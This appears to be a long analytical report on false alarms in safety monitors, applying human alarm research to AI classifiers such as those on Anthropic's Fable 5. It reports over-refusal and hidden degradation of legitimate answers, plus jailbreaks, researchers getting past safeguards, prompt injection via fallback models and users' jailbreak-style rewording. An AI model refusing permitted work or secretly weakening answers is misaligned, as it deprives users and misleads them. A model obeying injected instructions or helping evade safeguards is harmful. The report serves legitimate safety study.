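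People in the second experiment ignored fewer alarms in the second half than in the first, so repeated exposure did not seem to make them less responsive. But each half lasted only about 13 minutes, which is too short to show much about how a reviewer would respond after six months.

A company's reviewers can read the conversation, so they resemble the participants who could check. But a check in the experiment took seconds and was always right, whereas the Ash audit needed at least two psychologists for each conversation. The participants also practised with a buzzer that sounded after every wrong decision, and then saw the alarm's exact error rates. Reviewers who never learn what happened to a user may overestimate or underestimate how precise their alerts are.

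### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

A monitor affects behaviour when it is silent as well as when it raises an alarm. Meyer distinguished compliance, which is acting on an alarm, from reliance, which is trusting silence and getting on with other work. For example, a parent complies by calling a child after an alert, and relies on the monitor by assuming that the child is fine because no alert has come.

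In theory, false alarms should make people less willing to act on alarms but not less willing to trust silence, and misses should do the reverse. Whether to act on an alarm depends only on precision, the share of alarms that are correct, which false alarms lower. Whether to trust silence depends only on the share of silences that are correct, which misses lower.

To test this, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, divided 32 students into four groups. The students used a joystick to track a moving target and also had to report when a gauge left its safe range, which happened on 40 of 80 trials. Three groups had an automated aid that announced failures, with different kinds of error:

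| Aid | Correct alarms | False alarms | Misses | Average response after a true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.37 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.69 seconds |

Misses did not affect compliance. When the aid that missed four in five failures did raise an alarm, students responded as quickly as those with a perfect aid. False alarms made responses about four times as slow, slower than the 0.91 seconds of the group with no aid. The students still agreed with 93% of the true alarms, so they were probably checking the gauge themselves before responding, rather than ignoring the alarms.

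False alarms also damaged reliance, which the theory doesn't predict. The aid prone to false alarms never missed a failure, so students could safely trust its silence. Yet students with this aid tracked the target worse than those with a perfect aid even before any alarm had sounded, apparently because they kept glancing at the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms lower trust in the whole system because they are so noticeable, while a miss can go unnoticed.

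The evidence is mixed on whether false alarms also make people trust an alarm's silence less. An earlier flight simulation, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, tracked pilots' eye movements and found signs of this effect, but had too few pilots to be sure. Manzey and colleagues did not find it. When silence was right at least 86% of the time and participants had no way to check, they all trusted it, however many false alarms they had seen.

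Researchers also disagree about whether false alarms or misses do more harm overall. Colcombe (2006), in *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into Multi-Task Situations*, found that cockpit alerts with more false alarms worsened performance on other tasks. But in Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* (2007), a system with four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on the other task, and they defend higher false alarm rates on that basis. Alerts that interrupt a joystick task for a second or two may be too different to compare with alerts that interrupt it for longer, so neither result gives a ratio of false alarms to misses that a chatbot company could copy.

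Compliance is the more obvious problem for a company's reviewers, who see alerts all day but rarely find out about a miss, but reliance matters more for families. As Colcombe explains, people who trust a system with very few misses may stop checking for themselves, and are then especially likely to overlook its first miss. For example, a real parent might have trusted the silence from the American and Canadian test accounts that produced no warning about suicide.

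### Air traffic controllers and tornado warnings

The cry-wolf effect is harder to find outside the laboratory. Air traffic controllers get an automatic alert when two aircraft seem likely to come too close. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 of these alerts, 45% of them false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts responded to alerts less often, but the study found no evidence that they ignored true alerts or responded to them late. In many cases they had changed an aircraft's course before the alert came.

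*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009) compared five facilities and found that aircraft did not get too close to each other more often at those with more false alerts.

This is good evidence that skilled people can work with many false alarms, but a conversation monitor's alerts may be much less precise. Between 28% and 58% of the controllers' alerts were false, so precision was never below 42%. Participants in the Getty experiment still responded quickly at a lower precision than that. The example monitor's precision was 3.6% when 0.05% of turns were dangerous. Controllers were also watching the aircraft themselves, so alerts often gave them information they already had. When a conflict was hard to visualise, they depended more on the system's warnings but complied with them less.

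Weather warnings are closer to an alert that a parent receives, because the public gets few of them and has little training. Between 1986 and 2004, American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false, even after allowing for other differences between areas. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 12 to 29% more expected deaths. These figures compare places rather than individuals, so they can't show that the victims had heard a warning and ignored it.

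Other research on weather is divided. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) concludes that people become less likely to take early action against hazards with many false alarms. Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn that supports this, but adds that people who refuse to evacuate also mention travel costs, dangerous roads and looting, which better forecasts would not change. By contrast, *Reconsidering The "Conventional Wisdom"* finds strong support for weather warnings and challenges the idea that false alarms make people think a danger is less severe.

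Warning fatigue doesn't always build up with repetition. Bushfire CRC's *Warning fatigue is not a myth* summarises a doctoral study of Australians in bushfire areas, which found that fatigue reduced attention to warnings. Unexpectedly, fatigue was highest at the start of the fire season and then declined. If repetition were the main cause, fatigue should have grown as the warnings accumulated.

The evidence is strongest for rational discounting, which lack of time makes worse. Desensitisation may still matter over months or years, but these studies show little sign of it. Responding is also routine work for controllers, who move an aircraft, but expensive and disruptive for households, who have to leave home. A reviewer who only has to open a transcript may keep responding at a precision that would make a parent give up.

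### Two monitors and their reviewers

How people respond to alarms can change which monitor is better. Suppose 100 of 10,000 conversations are dangerous. Monitor A catches 95% of them and flags 10% of harmless conversations. Monitor B catches 70% and flags 0.5%. Their d′ values are about 2.9 and 3.1, so A is roughly the d′ = 3 example monitor with a low threshold, and B is roughly the same monitor with a high threshold.

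| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous conversations flagged | 95 | 70 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 990 | About 50 |
| Precision | 8.8% | 59% |
| Real cases acted on if the response rate equals precision | 8 | 41 |
| Real cases acted on if reviewers act on 90% of alerts | 86 | 63 |
| Real cases acted on if reviewers have time to read only 120 alerts | 11 | 70 |

If reviewers match their response rate to precision, as most of Bliss's students did, they act on five times as many real cases with B as with A. If they act on 90% of alerts from either, they act on about 23 more real cases with A, but also on 891 harmless conversations instead of 45. The last row assumes that reviewers pick alerts at random and recognise every real case they read. In that case, they find more real cases with A than with B only once they can read about 800 alerts.

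More generally, reviewers act on more real cases with A than with B only if their response rate to A's alerts is at least 74% of their response rate to B's (70 / 95 = 0.74). If they act on 90% of B's alerts, they would have to act on at least 66% of A's.

The experiments support either monitor, depending on whether people can check the alarms and have enough time to do so. Manzey and colleagues found that people who couldn't check responded to about 16% of alarms when precision was 10%. At that rate, people would act on only 15 of the real cases A flags, and B could match that with a response rate of 22%. At the same precision, people who could check and had enough time judged about 98% of alarms correctly. Even if every error was a missed real problem, they caught about 80% of the real ones. Applied to A, that rate gives 76 cases, more than B could achieve with perfect reviewers.

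A company can't tell whether its reviewers are picking out the real alerts by counting how many they act on. Perfect reviewers would act on 95 of A's 1,085 alerts, all of them real. Reviewers who chose alerts at random, at a rate equal to the share of A's alerts that are real, would also act on about 95, but only eight of those would be real. To tell these teams apart, the company could add conversations it knows are dangerous to the queue and count how many get a response, preferably during a busy week.

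## Claude Fable 5: false alarms in a widely used system

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with monitors that it expected to flag many harmless requests. No reviewer reads a flagged request before the system responds, so each false alarm affects the user. Over the next three months, the company explained this choice, tightened the monitors once and loosened them twice.

### A deliberately wide safety margin

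Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic released Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners. It released Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). In its launch announcement, Anthropic said that a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer flagged requests and that users would see a notice each time.

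The company worried that Fable 5 could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. It still wanted to release the model quickly, so it accepted broader classifiers than it would have liked. In biology and chemistry, it sent most requests to Opus 4.8, including ordinary ones.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the cyber classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, in effect lowering the threshold for blocking a request.

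The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to trick the safeguards. If a jailbreak lowers the scores of dangerous requests by one standard deviation, the example monitor, with d′ = 3 and a threshold of 2.33, catches 37% of them instead of 75%. Lowering the threshold by one standard deviation restores the 75% catch rate but raises the false alarm rate from 1% to about 9%.

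Fable 5 did well in attack tests before launch. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak (one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour). The UK's AI Security Institute did make some progress towards one. Another partner sent single harmful requests about cyberattacks, some disguised with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. The tests suggest the classifiers rarely miss blatant requests, but don't measure how many dangerous requests get through in real traffic.

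### Fallbacks in under 5% of sessions

At launch, Anthropic reported that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct alarms, so the share of sessions with a false alarm was lower, though probably not by much if few users were planning attacks. The figure came from early data, so it presumably describes testers and early customers.

Anthropic did not publish a per-turn rate or session lengths. If every session had ten turns and errors were independent, 5% per session would mean 0.5% per turn. With 50 turns, it would mean 0.1%. If errors clustered in certain sessions, the per-turn rate would be higher in both cases.

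False alarms add up over a session, so long sessions probably had a higher rate than the average. Anthropic advertised that Fable 5's lead over its other models was largest on long, complex tasks, so the users who gain most from it may also get the most false alarms.

The system card, which describes Anthropic's safety tests, reported very low rates of over-refusal on topics such as user wellbeing. Those rates cover refusals by the model itself, so a classifier can still block a user's request before the model replies.

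### A test with 120 exam questions

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small unsigned study, tested the classifiers on harmless multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard benchmark of academic knowledge. It sent the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects, each in a separate session with an instruction to reply with only a letter. It also sent the same questions to Opus 4.8 as a control.

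| Subject | Questions | Blocked on Fable 5 | Blocked on Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 | 15 (100%) | 0 |
| Virology | 15 | 11 (73%) | 0 |
| College chemistry | 15 | 9 (60%) | 0 |
| College medicine | 15 | 8 (53%) | 0 |
| Computer security | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 120 | 43 (36%) | 0 |

One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes, and another was about how long muscles take to restore their phosphocreatine after intense exercise. Because Opus 4.8 answered everything, the wording of the prompts and the testing software can't explain the blocks.

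The overall block rate of 36% depends on which subjects the questions covered. Half the questions were about biology, chemistry or medicine, and the classifiers blocked 72% of those and none of the others. A test with fewer biology questions would have produced a much lower rate.

The study also covers only one point in time and uses only 15 questions per subject. None of the 45 questions in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics were blocked, but the true rate for those subjects could still be as high as about 6%. The study emphasizes that the classifiers blocked school biology more often than virology, but a gap that large between two groups of 15 would arise by chance about one time in ten. The gap between biology and mathematics is far too large to be due to chance.

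It also fits Anthropic's account of a launch in which the company deliberately blocked most biology, but Anthropic later called such blocks false positives.

A low average can hide a group of users for whom the system barely works. Suppose that 3% of sessions are about biology or chemistry and 90% of those trigger a fallback, compared with 2% of all other sessions. The overall rate is then 4.6%, still under 5%, but a biologist gets the weaker model in nine sessions out of ten. Biology and chemistry would also account for 58% of sessions with a fallback. These figures are invented, since Anthropic has not published fallback rates by profession or subject.

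The harm a block does depends on the product. In an ordinary chat, a school student whose question goes to Opus 4.8 loses very little, because Opus 4.8 can answer it. The study ran its questions through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, where each block produced an error and no answer. When one AI agent hands work to others, one such error can stop the whole job.

### Hidden limits on AI development

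Anthropic also launched Fable 5 with a safeguard that users could not see. When a user asked for help developing frontier language models, the safeguard made Fable 5's answers less effective instead of passing the request to another model. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quoted the methods from the system card, which included altering the prompt, steering the model's internal activity and making small changes to its trained weights.

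Anthropic estimated that these limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The 0.03% is separate from the 5%, which counts sessions with a visible fallback. The affected organisations would see a much larger share of their own traffic limited. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organisations, each sending an average amount, the limits would weaken about 30% of their requests.

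A hidden false alarm is worse for the user than a visible one. Someone who gets a poor answer from what appears to be Fable 5 has no reason to rephrase the request or try another model, and may trust the answer. The user also can't report the mistake, so the company loses a way to find its false alarms.

AI researchers objected strongly. One critic quoted by Fortune (2026) argued that concentrating such capabilities slows scientific progress, an objection to the limits themselves as well as to their secrecy. Within two days of the launch, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limits visible, according to *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). Willison welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop the limits altogether.

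Making the limits visible may lead to more false alarms. A developer who can see a block can reword the request until it gets through, so the classifier has to block a wider range of requests to stop the same people.

### A stricter classifier in July

On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards and have the model identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability. The controls barred foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

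Anthropic found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It concluded that the researchers had entered the safety margin but had not reached anything dangerous. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

The company conceded that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more. If its assessment of the technique was right, accepting these extra false alarms prevented little direct harm. But it probably helped end a suspension of nearly three weeks, which was far worse for users than a few fallbacks.

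Later in July, Anthropic published a list of what the cyber classifiers should and should not block:

| Category | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, malware development | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in), writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
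| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, responding to security incidents | Allow |

Under this scheme, blocking a professional penetration tester counts as a correct alarm, even if the tester has the client's permission. A better classifier wouldn't solve this problem if its only input were the text, because an attacker could send exactly the same request. It would also need information about who sent the request and whether they had permission.

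Shortly after the launch, Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the security training organisation SANS Institute, complained to the trade publication CSO that Fable 5 had routed routine security tasks, including incident response, to Opus 4.8. Anthropic now lists incident response as benign, so at least some of these cases were false alarms by its own definition. The exam-question study would not have found them, because its questions covered security concepts and included no practical security work.

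### Fewer biology fallbacks in August

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Fable 5 would now usually answer questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design would still go to another model, so professional biologists gained much less than students and patients.

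To make the change, Anthropic rewrote the rules defining which content the classifier should block, and described harmless uses in more detail. It consulted experts inside and outside the company, then retrained the classifier on new data produced from the revised rules. It said it could have done this work before releasing Fable 5, but only by delaying the model for weeks or months.

The reduction in false alarms looks large partly because the starting rate was so high. Anthropic acknowledged that it had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. A classifier that recognises ordinary health questions removes many of those false alarms, but it may still do badly on difficult cases, such as telling vaccine research from weapons research.

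A higher threshold alone could also have produced some of the fall. Anthropic said the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but gave no miss rate for either version. If both versions catch 99% of dangerous requests, the update is almost entirely an improvement, but if the new one catches only 98%, misses have doubled.

Anthropic had also changed the fallback for biology from Opus 4.8 to the more capable Opus 5. This makes each remaining false alarm less harmful but doesn't change how many there are.

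### Fewer cyber interventions in September

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Anthropic said in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) that the release addressed customers' feedback on price, data retention and safeguards. According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a software blogger's analysis of the release (paddo, 2026), Anthropic said the cyber safeguards would produce 60% fewer false positives and Claude Code users would see about 60% fewer interventions per session.

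Interventions fell partly because Fable 5.1 permits more. It lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, while requests for exploits and penetration testing still go to Opus 4.8. If false alarms and total interventions both fell by about 60%, then either nearly all interventions had been false alarms or correct interventions fell by a similar proportion. Allowing a category that the classifiers used to block would reduce correct interventions even if the classifiers became no more accurate.

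The meaning of the 60% reduction also depends on its baseline. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the new model says that its safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, before the stricter July classifier. If the reduction is instead measured from July, some of it only reversed that month's increase. Anthropic also kept a wide safety margin because the new model is better at cyberattacks, and said that the safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

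At the September launch, Anthropic again cited an 85% reduction in biology alarms on harmless questions. This is probably the same improvement it had announced earlier, because the system card says that Fable 5.1 has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

In *Claude Fable 5.1*, a post on the software vendor Waxell's blog, Kelly argues that customers now have to do the screening that Anthropic has given up. That is a reasonable concern about newly permitted requests, such as searches for vulnerabilities. It doesn't apply to false alarms on ordinary debugging, because those alarms never protected anyone.

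### Effects on benchmark scores

Fallbacks also lowered Fable's benchmark scores. The size of the drop depends on whether testers give a blocked task zero or score the fallback model's output.

AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* reports that Fable 5 scored about 10 points lower on the Apex Sway benchmark after its return in July than it had in June. Suppose Fable 5 would normally solve 60% of the tasks. If blocked tasks score zero, a 10-point drop means that the classifiers blocked about 17% of tasks. If Opus 4.8 takes over blocked tasks and solves 45% of them, the classifiers must have blocked about 67%. The drop is evidence that users were worse off, but it gives almost no information about the false alarm rate unless we know how blocked tasks were scored.

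Anthropic's results allow a more direct comparison, because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks in fields such as physics simulation and formal proofs, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic attributed the gap to its cyber safeguards intervening on some tasks. As paddo points out, none of the listed fields is cybersecurity, so the interventions were probably false alarms.

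The exact size of the gap is less certain. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so part of the 5.1-point difference could be chance. Anthropic also ran the test with an earlier, less precise version of the safeguards, so the gap may be smaller in the released model.

On two other benchmarks, OSWorld and AutomationBench, Anthropic scored Fable zero on any task where the safeguards intervened. That underestimates what a user gets when Opus 4.8 completes the task, but is fair for someone whose software stops with an error. Scores with the safeguards on can also go out of date quickly. The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* notes that Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time, and that a score without them describes a model the public can't use.

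### When the fallback model is easier to attack

A fallback can reduce security as well as answer quality. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in a file or web page that an AI agent reads, and agents are vulnerable to this. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with its normal safeguards on, many of these attacks caused a fallback to Opus 4.8, which has weaker defences against them.

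In one coding test described by paddo, 64% of requests went to a fallback model, and every successful attack came from that model's responses. None came from the 2,826 responses that Fable 5.1 wrote. In a computer-use test, 21 of 29 successful attacks involved a fallback, and the other eight succeeded against Fable 5.1 without one.

These numbers exaggerate the difference between the models, because the classifiers sent the requests that looked most dangerous to another model and left Fable 5.1 with easier ones. They still suggest that false alarms create a risk users are unlikely to notice. A developer whose harmless session triggers a false alarm may continue with a model that is easier for someone else to hijack.

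Anthropic found a similar effect in its alignment tests, which look for misbehaviour such as deception or helping with misuse. Fable 5.1 with fallbacks did slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. A company that uses fallbacks therefore needs to test the weaker model on the kinds of request it will receive.

### Wider access in November

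Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, kept strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Anthropic had recently expanded the two verification programs through which organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Verification gives Anthropic information that a classifier lacks when a penetration tester and a criminal send the same request. It can remove false alarms for the tester without raising the threshold for everyone else. But verification takes time, and it suits a hospital or security company better than a student with one question about viruses. Users outside the programs still depend on the classifiers to identify their requests as harmless.

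## How users respond to refusals, warnings and interruptions

A false alarm may annoy a user, who may then reword the request, hide whatever set off the monitor, ignore the message or leave. Researchers have measured some of these reactions much better than others. Votes and experiments show how much people dislike refusals, and public chat logs show how often they reword their requests. The best evidence on how people ignore such messages comes from web browsers, not chatbots. Researchers have measured how often people drop a conversation, but the evidence that they give up the product is mostly anecdotal.

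### Dissatisfaction

On the website Chatbot Arena, users put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer or declare a tie. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) used a classifier to find refusals in nearly 50,000 of these comparisons. Ordinary answers won 36% of the time, but refusals on ethical grounds won only 8%, according to *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026).

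These were real users asking their own questions, but some of the refused requests were presumably harmful, so the gap doesn't measure only their dislike of false alarms. A refusal also looks worse next to a competing full answer than it would on its own.

Companies often have one AI model grade another's answers. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, found that AI judges rate ethical refusals more favourably than users do. A company that relied on such judges would underestimate how much its refusals annoy people.

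The wording of a refusal strongly affects how users rate it. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave 480 people requests to send to a chatbot, asked them to imagine a harmless or malicious motive for each, and collected 3,840 ratings of prepared answers. People liked full answers best and flat refusals least. Of the refusals, they preferred partial compliance, which gives general information, leaves out usable detail and never mentions that it is refusing. It lowered ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Refusals that gave a reason or suggested another topic fell in between.

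The imagined motive had almost no effect on ratings overall, and people who imagined a malicious motive disliked being refused at least as much as people who imagined a harmless one. A company therefore can't tell from complaints and low ratings which of its alarms were false.

Partial compliance also has a drawback that single ratings can't measure. A user who gets a vague answer may not realise the chatbot held anything back, which was the objection to Fable 5's hidden limits on AI development.

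Politely explaining refusals may stop helping over a long conversation. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people each rated 18 answers from a system that refused never, occasionally or often. Explanations made people more satisfied with occasional refusals but not with frequent ones. The system refused because it lacked knowledge, not for safety, but the result suggests that a polite explanation may help least with the users who get the most false alarms. People were also more satisfied with wrong answers than with refusals, even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than correct ones.

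### Rewording and concealment

Most people who stay after a refusal try again. Kireyev had an AI model classify 3,046 messages that users sent after a chatbot refused their opening request. Of the non-empty messages, 58% retried or rephrased the request, and another 20% used jailbreak-style tactics such as role-play or threats. After the chatbot answered a request, only 6.5% used such tactics. Complaints were eight times as common after a refusal.

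In one sample of GPT-3.5 conversations, 41% of the user messages after a refusal were empty. An empty message made the model generate another reply, which often contained what it had just refused to write.

An automated moderation tool gave every opening request at least a slight risk score, so some of these users probably did want something harmful. The categories also don't separate rewording from concealment. A novelist might add "this is for chapter nine", which gives a monitor more information, or replace "suicide" with a euphemism, which removes some. If people at risk learn the same euphemisms, the monitor will miss more of these people, just as Llama Guard 3 missed more of Karne's requests when they were most indirect.

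Rewording helps an honest user only if the system responds to the new information. Early tests of over-refusal used single messages, so they couldn't measure whether it does. XSTest, by Röttger and colleagues, contains 250 safe prompts that look unsafe, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). OR-Bench, by Cui and colleagues, expanded the idea to 80,000 prompts. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reports that current models refuse so few of these prompts that the tests are nearly saturated.

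The remaining refusals can affect people with good reasons to ask. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) tested 20 models on 610 mental health conversations, and only two models refused any. Claude Opus 5 refused ten, mostly questions about psychiatric medication and requests from clinicians about patient care. Claude Fable 5 refused three, all about Alzheimer's and similar diseases.

Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, tested what happens after the first reply. They took 398 requests that look harmful, gave each a harmless purpose, and had an AI model play the user in 5,970 conversations with 14 chatbots. They then measured how much of the harmless information the user needed each chatbot supplied:

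| What the simulated user did | Needed information supplied, lowest to highest chatbot |
|---|---|
| Asked once without explaining | 11–38% |
| Asked once and stated the purpose | 25–72% |
| Continued the conversation without explaining | 15–50% |
| Explained the purpose during the conversation | 37–75% |

When the user gave a legitimate reason, the chatbot's next reply contained about 16 percentage points more of the needed information than its average reply, but when the user protested without giving a reason, it contained 7 points less than average. Protest is a natural reaction to a false alarm, so a user who doesn't know that giving a reason works better may get even less help.

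A dishonest user can also claim a harmless purpose. When simulated users explained themselves, the share of conversations with at least one harmful reply rose for every chatbot, by 4 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 56 for Qwen3-Next-80B. Haiku still supplied about half of the needed information, so a chatbot can respond to explanations without becoming much easier to misuse. A separate monitor may be less flexible, especially if the explanation repeats the words that triggered it.

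### Whether one refusal leads to another

A false alarm would do more harm if it also made the chatbot less likely to answer questions later in the conversation. Jordan tested nine models and found that an earlier refusal on an unrelated topic made five of them less likely to answer a later question and two more likely. Answering an ordinary question first also made a later answer less likely, so having any earlier turn may explain part of the drop. All the questions asked for a negative opinion about some kind of institution, and the results may differ for other requests.

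Something the user said earlier can also cause repeated refusals. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (Li, Chen and Saphra, 2024) found that a short self-introduction changed how often GPT-3.5 refused the request that followed. The model refused requests for restricted information more often when the introduction described a woman than when it described a man, and its refusal rate also varied with the user's favourite football team. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but if a current system did the same, rewording one request wouldn't help much while the introduction stayed in the conversation, and users would have a reason to reveal less about themselves.

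### Repeated crisis messages

A person who has just mentioned suicide may not want a helpline number, and chatbots vary greatly in how long they keep suggesting outside help. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, in which the user disclosed suicidal thoughts, declined outside help up to ten times and then changed the subject to medieval history.

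In every conversation, the chatbot suggested outside help at least once. After the user first declined, Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped suggesting it, while Gemini 3.7 Flash almost always continued through all ten refusals. In 54% of conversations, the chatbot brought up outside help again after the subject changed. The researchers tested the models without the extra safety features of consumer apps, so a real user might also see a banner.

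The chatbots that stopped urging outside help soonest were the most likely to present themselves as the user's support, which could make the user less inclined to talk to anyone else. Only 2% of the replies that urged outside help asked what was keeping the user from seeking it.

Because the user was a script, the study can't show whether repetition persuades people or drives them away. Other research gives some reason to expect people in distress to disclose less. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Lucas, Gratch and colleagues had people talk to a virtual interviewer. Those who believed a computer controlled it reported less fear of disclosing and showed more sadness than those who believed a person did. A crisis message might make a user wonder whether someone is reading the conversation, and on ChatGPT a human reviewer may be reading it.

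According to *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), when a chatbot repeats a refusal word for word, the user either escalates or stops the conversation. Nepal and colleagues cite evidence that people with more severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help, so those who most need a crisis message may be the most likely to reject it.

A trial by Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) suggests that an automated message can lead people towards help. It took place on Koko, an online peer support service that used machine learning to detect users in crisis. Users who received a short automated exchange about their reasons for not contacting a crisis service were 23% more likely to report using one than users who received the standard referral. The trial relied on users' own reports, and because both groups received a message, it can't show whether some people would have said more without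 one.

Together, these studies give companies reason to ask what is stopping a user from contacting a crisis line before repeating its number, though they don't settle whether crisis messages make people in distress say less.

### ChatGPT's change of model

In September 2025 OpenAI began using a more cautious version of GPT-5 to answer some emotional messages in ChatGPT, even when the user had chosen GPT-4o, which many people valued for its warmth. Users complained on social media that OpenAI was switching models without telling them, that ordinary sadness could trigger the switch, and that they were paying for a model they didn't always get. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded that the switch applied to individual messages and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

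Nobody can estimate from these complaints how many users minded the switch, because people who welcomed it or never noticed it had little reason to post. Many users were also already angry because OpenAI had briefly withdrawn GPT-4o the month before.

The episode still suggests that fallback to another model can be hard on some users. A student whose biology question goes to a slightly weaker model loses little, but an upset user who has come to rely on a particular model's manner may lose most of what they came for, even if the replacement gives better advice. A visible notice, as in Claude, would have addressed the complaint about secrecy but not this loss.

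### Ignoring repeated notices

In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million security warnings in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Users clicked past 7% to 23% of malware and phishing warnings, depending on the browser and warning type. They clicked past 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, which a harmless site with a badly configured certificate can easily trigger.

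This pattern fits rational discounting, because people ignored the less reliable kind of warning more often. But Firefox users clicked past only 33% of insecure-connection warnings, so warning design or differences between the two browsers' users probably mattered too.

Browser research also gives clearer evidence of desensitisation than the alarm experiments. Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains while showing them security warnings, and found that activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance and colleagues followed people for three weeks as they installed phone apps and saw warnings about privacy permissions. People heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was much smaller when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

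A novelist who writes about suicide for six hours a day could see Claude's crisis banner three times daily, even though it waits two hours before reappearing. Ignoring it does no harm while the danger is fictional, but the novelist may also overlook it in a real crisis months later. Changing the banner's appearance might keep the novelist noticing it for longer, but showing it less often to people who don't need it would address the cause.

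A browser warning usually blocks the page until the user makes a choice, while a banner can appear beside a conversation without interrupting it. People may therefore learn to overlook banners even faster than browser warnings.

### Leaving the conversation

Kireyev estimated how much a refusal changed the chance that the user sent another message by comparing many near-identical requests, some refused and some answered, and adjusting for the remaining differences in content and risk score. Such comparisons are possible because chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a request from one user and answer the identical request from another. For example, one request for an invented cartoon episode appears word for word in ten conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which refused it nine times and answered it once.

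The data came from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat and covered 15 models in 19 samples, 13 of them large enough for a precise estimate. In seven of the 13, a refusal reduced the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. Here are some of the WildChat results:

| Model | Sample | Change in chance of another message | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
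| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Risky messages | −17.4 points | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | Risky messages | −13.4 points | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | Risky messages | −9.8 points | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | Risky messages from general traffic | −7.6 points | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| GPT-4o | Risky messages | −2.9 points | −4.4 to −1.5 |
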